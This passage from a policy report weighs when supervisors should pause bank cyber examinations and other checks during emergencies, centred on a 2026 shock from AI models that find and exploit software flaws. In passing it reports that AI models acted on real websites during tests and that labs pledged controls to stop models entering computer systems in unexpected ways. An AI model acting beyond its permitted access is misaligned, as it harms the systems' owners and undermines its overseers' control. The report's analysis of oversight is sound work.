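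The main argument for the 2026 pause was that examinations take engineers away from urgent repairs, but none of these studies measured that effect. They can show the risks of a pause, but not whether the time saved outweighs them. A supervisor with enough similar banks could find out by postponing examinations at randomly chosen banks and comparing how quickly those banks and the others repaired their most serious flaws. The eight largest American banks are too few for such a test, but the ECB supervises more than a hundred banks and has already allowed its teams to postpone inspections.

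## What the cases share and where they differ

No supervisor has postponed examinations at random, so the best evidence on relief as a whole comes from comparing cases that differ in many ways at once.

| Case | Trigger | Relief | Whose time it freed | Substitute check | Sunset | Public record | Backlog or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed and OCC, 2026 | Mythos Preview | Pause of some cyber exams at the largest banks | Banks' engineers, examiners | Continued contact | None known | Unnamed sources | Unknown |
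| ECB, 2026 | AI models that find and exploit flaws | Later questionnaire, possible delays to inspections | Banks' IT risk staff | Action plans | February 2027 for the questionnaire, none for inspections | Published letter | No new figures until 2027, delayed inspections uncounted |
| NIST, 2026 | Rising submissions, lapsed contract | No routine analysis outside three priority groups | NIST's analysts | Submitters' own data | None | Published criteria | Most of the old backlog left unanalysed |
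| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Models acted on real websites | No live internet in internal tests | Nobody's (the aim was safety) | Offline tests | A condition that Anthropic judges | Company statements | Less realistic tests |
| EU AI Act, 2026 | Late technical standards | Later start for high-risk duties | Makers of high-risk systems | None | Fixed new dates | Published law | Protection starts 12 to 16 months late |
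| Year 2000 | Date fault in software | Freeze on new rules and system changes | Programmers | Year 2000 examinations | 31 March 2000 | Published in advance | 207 overdue FDIC examinations, cause uncertain |
| Fed, 2020 | Pandemic | Pause of most exams at banks under $100 billion, 90 more days for findings | Banks' managers, examiners | Remote monitoring | Planned review, no end date for the pause | Published statements | Unknown |
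| Drug factories, 2020 | Pandemic | Pause of most inspections | Few people's (the aim was safety) | Records requests | None | Auditors' counts | About 3,700 fewer inspections in four years |
| Nursing homes, 2020 | Pandemic | Pause of standard surveys | State surveyors | Infection-control surveys | None | Auditors' counts | 71% of homes overdue by May 2021 |
| EPA, 2020 | Pandemic | No penalties for some missed monitoring | Factories' staff | Almost none | Added later | Published policy, few notices from factories | 40% fewer smokestack tests in two months |
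| Basel III since 2020 | Pandemic, then slow adoption abroad | Later start for capital rules | Risk specialists | Earlier capital rules | New dates, often moved | Published decisions | Years of delay, no American start date |
| Dallas thrifts, 1983 | Office move, resignations | Unplanned loss of most supervision | Nobody's | None | None | Later research | About 24 extra failures, costing $5.4 billion |

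The largest losses followed long gaps in checks, as at the Dallas thrifts, foreign drug factories and nursing homes. This pattern may partly reflect who counted the losses, since auditors and researchers took years to produce the figures in the last column. Nobody has published such figures for the 2026 cases, so the missing figures in the table do not mean the losses were small.

### When an hour is worth moving

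An oversight body should move an hour of skilled work from scheduled checks to an emergency for as long as it can expect the hour to prevent more harm there. In symbols, the hour should move while

*k* × *E* > *R* + *D* + *I*

- *E* is the expected harm that an hour of emergency work prevents.
- *k* is the share of each freed hour that really goes to the emergency.
- *R* is the harm that the scheduled check would have prevented directly, by finding a weakness.
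- *D* is the harm from lost deterrence, because firms expect fewer visits.
- *I* is the harm from lost information, because the body will know less when it next has to make a decision about the firm.

A sensible body postpones its least useful checks first, so *R* rises with each further hour it moves to the emergency team. The team starts with its most urgent jobs, so *E* falls. The body should stop moving hours when the two sides are equal.

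In this example with invented numbers, a supervisor pauses its cyber exams, which frees 1,000 hours of bank engineers' time a month. The engineers spend 60% of that time on urgent repairs, and each hour of repairs prevents an average of €1,000 of damage, so each freed hour prevents an average of €600. The cost of skipping exams starts low and rises every month as flaws go unnoticed, managers relax and the supervisor's knowledge goes out of date.

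| Month | Gain per freed hour (*k* × *E*) | *R* | *D* | *I* | Cost per freed hour | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €600 | €200 | €20 | €30 | €250 | €350 |
| 2 | €600 | €230 | €60 | €60 | €350 | €250 |
| 3 | €600 | €260 | €100 | €90 | €450 | €150 |
| 4 | €600 | €290 | €140 | €120 | €550 | €50 |
| 5 | €600 | €320 | €180 | €150 | €650 | −€50 |
| 9 | €600 | €440 | €340 | €270 | €1,050 | −€450 |

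If the emergency lasts three months and the supervisor then ends the pause, the pause prevents €750,000 more damage than it causes. If the emergency lasts nine months and the pause continues throughout, it does more harm than good from the fifth month. The whole gain is gone after eight months, and after nine the pause has caused €450,000 more damage than it prevented. The supervisor may still be tempted to extend it, because an hour of repairs is worth as much in the ninth month as in the first. In this example the best pause lasts four months, even if the emergency goes on for years.

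The best length for the pause also depends on the other numbers. If an hour of repairs prevented €1,500 of damage, the pause would be worth keeping for seven months. If engineers spent only a fifth of the freed time on repairs, the pause would not be worth starting. If the supervisor gave no end date, managers might relax at once. *D* would then be €220 from the start, and the first month's gain would fall from €350 to €150 per hour. The example leaves out the time needed to catch up afterwards. Including it would make the best pause even shorter.

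No supervisor can measure all these values, but the rule shows that a long emergency is a poor reason for a long pause. The emergency of 2026 has already lasted more than one quarter. Anand and colleagues reported that in October, five months after the reports of the American pause, a senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months. That month the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used two AI tools, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, to hack South Korean banks.

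### Firms that neglected known weaknesses

An extension in 2026 gives more time to banks that ignored their examiners and does little for those that repaired their systems in 2025. If banks come to expect such extensions, they have less reason to act on the next supervisory finding. Research showing that banks took more risk after unexpected leniency suggests that this danger is real.

On the other hand, criminals can exploit an open flaw no matter who is to blame for it, and the most neglectful bank probably has the most repairs to do. Refusing it any relief would keep its engineers busy with examiners when customers most need them to fix its systems.

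A supervisor can largely resolve this conflict by choosing which deadlines to extend. Buch told banks to fix open findings on IT security without delay and offered flexibility mainly on unrelated work. A bank with many old security findings therefore gets less relief than a careful one. The Fed's 2020 extension was less fair in this respect because it gave almost every finding the same 90 days.

Withdrawing a finding can reward neglect even more than extending its deadline does. The Fed's open findings at the largest US banks fell from 230 to 121 in the second half of 2025, and those at community banks fell from 1,359 to 1,007, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). Bowman said the Fed had closed or downgraded some findings because they did not fit its new principles. Banks presumably corrected others, but these totals don't separate corrected findings from withdrawn ones. The Fed could publish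 a count of each.

### Relief that outlives its reason

Critics of relief also fear that it will become permanent. This is hard to judge in 2026 because American agencies were also reducing ordinary supervision. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September that up to 188 more community banks could qualify for the longer, 18-month exam cycle. That change carried out a housing law and was not emergency relief. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the two agencies' August standards also limit "lookbacks", or reviews of a bank's past activity. Supervision as a whole may therefore be lighter than before even if every paused cyber exam resumes on time.

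Relief can be temporary. The leverage-ratio relief of 2020 had an expiry date and ended on schedule. The Bank of England, however, set no end date when it paused its liquidity exercise, and it never resumed the exercise.

Relief should usually end on a set calendar date. A supervisor that promises to resume checks "when the emergency is over" may never have to, because the change in the threat is long-term, according to Buch. Hazardous tests, such as Anthropic's, are an exception.

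Some relief should become permanent. If the ECB found that nobody had needed the answers to half of its questionnaire, it should delete those questions. But it should decide this openly, after reviewing what the answers were for, because nobody has to defend the decision if a supervisor simply never resumes a check.

### What has to stay secret

Exam documents could help an attacker, so banks have good reasons to want some secrecy. AFME asked the ECB to request only aggregate information and to give banks more assurance that the ECB's own systems were secure. AFME also wanted banks to be able to repair a flaw before disclosing it to anyone, "even to a regulator".

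AFME's request for aggregate information is reasonable for routine reports. Letting banks stay silent until they have fixed a flaw is riskier, because other banks may have the same one. If a bank needs three weeks to fix a flaw in a widely used payments program, the supervisor can't warn the others during that time.

American regulators chose a compromise in July. According to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026), they rely on a bank's managers to identify highly sensitive documents, such as network diagrams and detailed test results, and then consider extra protection for them. The Federal Reserve (2026) stressed that the agencies would have access to this information at all times during an examination. An industry document, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial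 Regulators*, describes how banks can provide access through an application they host, by screen-sharing, or on site.

Screen-sharing has the same weakness as the FDA's video tours, because the firm controls what the examiner sees. Although it works well for a document the examiner has asked for by name, it is a poor way to find something nobody has mentioned. On-site reading is better for this because the examiner can ask for another file on the spot.

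None of this requires keeping the terms of a pause secret, since they reveal little about any bank's defences. The ECB published its postponement, and news of the American pause leaked anyway. If an agency cannot publish a detail, it can give that detail to its inspector general. Inspectors general at other agencies produced much of what is known about the pauses of 2020.

Supervisors may also be reconsidering how much information must stay confidential. In August the OCC proposed allowing the disclosure of some non-public information without its prior approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

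### Pausing checks in the area under threat

The staff time a check takes and its chance of finding something the bank does not know are a better guide to whether to postpone it than its subject is. Postponing a mortgage lending review looks safer than postponing a cyber exam during a cyber emergency, but the review takes up few of the people who can repair software, so *k* is close to zero. Cyber exams take up many of those people, so *k* is high, but they also find the weaknesses that attackers are looking for, so *R* is high too.

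AFME asked for relief from three kinds of check and said that granting it would have "limited impact to regulatory objectives". That claim is most plausible for the IT questionnaire, which collects facts the bank already has. It is less plausible for inspections and least plausible for threat-led penetration tests, in which testers may get in through a weakness nobody at the bank had noticed. A brief postponement of a penetration test may still be justified if it lets the testers use the new AI models. Warren's letter to Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee published, cites security experts who think the standards for such tests are quickly going out of date.

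A supervisor should therefore postpone paperwork in the threatened area first and keep short practical tests. For example, an examiner could choose 20 internet-facing servers and check whether each has the latest security updates. This would take far less of the bank's engineering time than a full exam and might reveal a server the bank had forgotten.

### Adding capacity

The decision rule assumes a fixed number of skilled hours. When Fed supervisors have had to move hours within a fixed total, small banks have tended to lose them. Estimates in slides from the New York Fed imply that, other things being equal, supervisors spent about 90% more hours on banks with at least $10 billion of assets after 2008 than before, and about 17% fewer on smaller banks. According to VoxEU, when some banks in a Federal Reserve district are in distress, supervisors there take time from small banks and spend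 the same amount as before on large ones. Small banks face the same AI-assisted attackers, so adding skilled hours is better than moving them if the extra hours can arrive in time.

Borrowing specialists is the fastest way to get expertise. The best evidence is still the 1986 blitz in the Dallas district, where the extra risk-taking stopped growing once 250 outside staff arrived. Noonan and colleagues reported that in 2026 many large American banks were working directly with federal intelligence agencies to map threats. PwC reported that in June the White House ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for, confirming and repairing software flaws, so that one team can confirm a flaw for thousands of users.

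In 1986 the staff came from districts that could spare them, but an AI cyber shock hits banks, hospitals and power companies at once, so every agency wants the same specialists. Rewards for outsiders who report security flaws can bring in more people. Warren's letter mentions a Defense Department programme, launched in 2016, that found more than 2,100 flaws. Such programmes now also need staff to screen out AI-generated reports of flaws that don't exist.

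Shared examinations save time by checking a common supplier once. Suppose 200 banks use the same payments company and examiners spend 20 hours on it at each bank. That comes to 4,000 hours, whereas a thorough examination of the company itself might take 400. Outside vendors are also a security risk, and were responsible for 30% of data breaches across all industries in 2025, according to Warren's letter. Gould's plan to concentrate on technology suppliers moves toward shared examinations, and according to PwC, the Fed said in June that its reviews of large banks would duplicate less of other regulators' work. But a mistake in a shared examination affects all 200 banks, so a second agency should repeat part of the work at the most important suppliers.

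Outside auditors can add capacity without adding government staff. Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House in December to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. The controls should keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

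These pledges are voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Under the deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have little to check the company against. A company that hires its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. At Keystone, the West Virginia bank that failed in 1999, examiners may have relied too much on audited accounts.

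A government centre could check samples of the auditors' work, but it would need some political independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at CAISSI, the American testing centre, were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

Supervisors can also use AI. The OCC was trying out Mythos in May, and in November the ECB told finance ministers that digital tools were making its supervision "more efficient, effective and risk-based". Neither appears to have published how many hours such tools save. Comparing more than a hundred action plans is a promising use, since a language model can quickly list the plans that never mention open-source software. But a bank can also use a language model to write a plan that mentions everything. To test how far it can trust such a tool, the ECB could have examiners read a random sample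 of the plans without seeing the tool's results, then count what the examiners and the tool each missed.

Most of these methods still need experienced people to judge the results. The FDA's new investigators needed two to three years before they could inspect foreign factories alone. Hiring would therefore have helped little in May 2026, but it makes sense for a threat that supervisors expect to last.

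### Tests for sound relief

The cases support eight tests. "Measured" means a study or an auditor's count supports the test, although none of these studies or counts measured relief during an AI capability shock.

| Test | Main support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The relief frees people who can work on the emergency. | Cyber exams and urgent repairs often need the same engineers | Judgement |
| Firms in poor condition stay under examination. | Information about weak banks goes out of date faster, and supervisors can foresee most failures | Measured |
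| Known weaknesses in the threatened area keep their deadlines. | Banks took more risk after unexpected leniency | Partly measured |
| The relief ends on a fixed date unless the body renews it. | Extra risk built up over two years in the Dallas district, and the leverage relief expired on schedule | Partly measured |
| The body sets an order and a deadline for clearing the backlog. | Slow restarts seem to explain more of the nursing-home backlog than the suspension does | Measured, but only roughly |
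| The substitute check can detect the main danger. | Infection-control surveys found no deficiencies at many nursing homes with extreme outbreaks | Partly measured |
| Some random checks continue. | Random safety inspections cut injuries in California, but extra random visits achieved little in Gujarat | Mixed results |
| The body publishes the scope, the end date and the number of postponed checks. | Outsiders can judge the pauses of 2020 far better than the American pause of 2026 | Judgement |

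The first test matters most and is one of the easiest to measure. Relief that doesn't free useful staff has drawbacks and no benefits, unless it is a pause that protects people from harm. Before the next shock, a supervisor could ask ten banks to record how many hours their security engineers spend on a cyber exam and what work they postpone to do it. If the exam takes 50 hours, pausing it would hardly speed up repairs at a bank with hundreds of people working on them, but the case for a short pause is much stronger if it takes 5,000.
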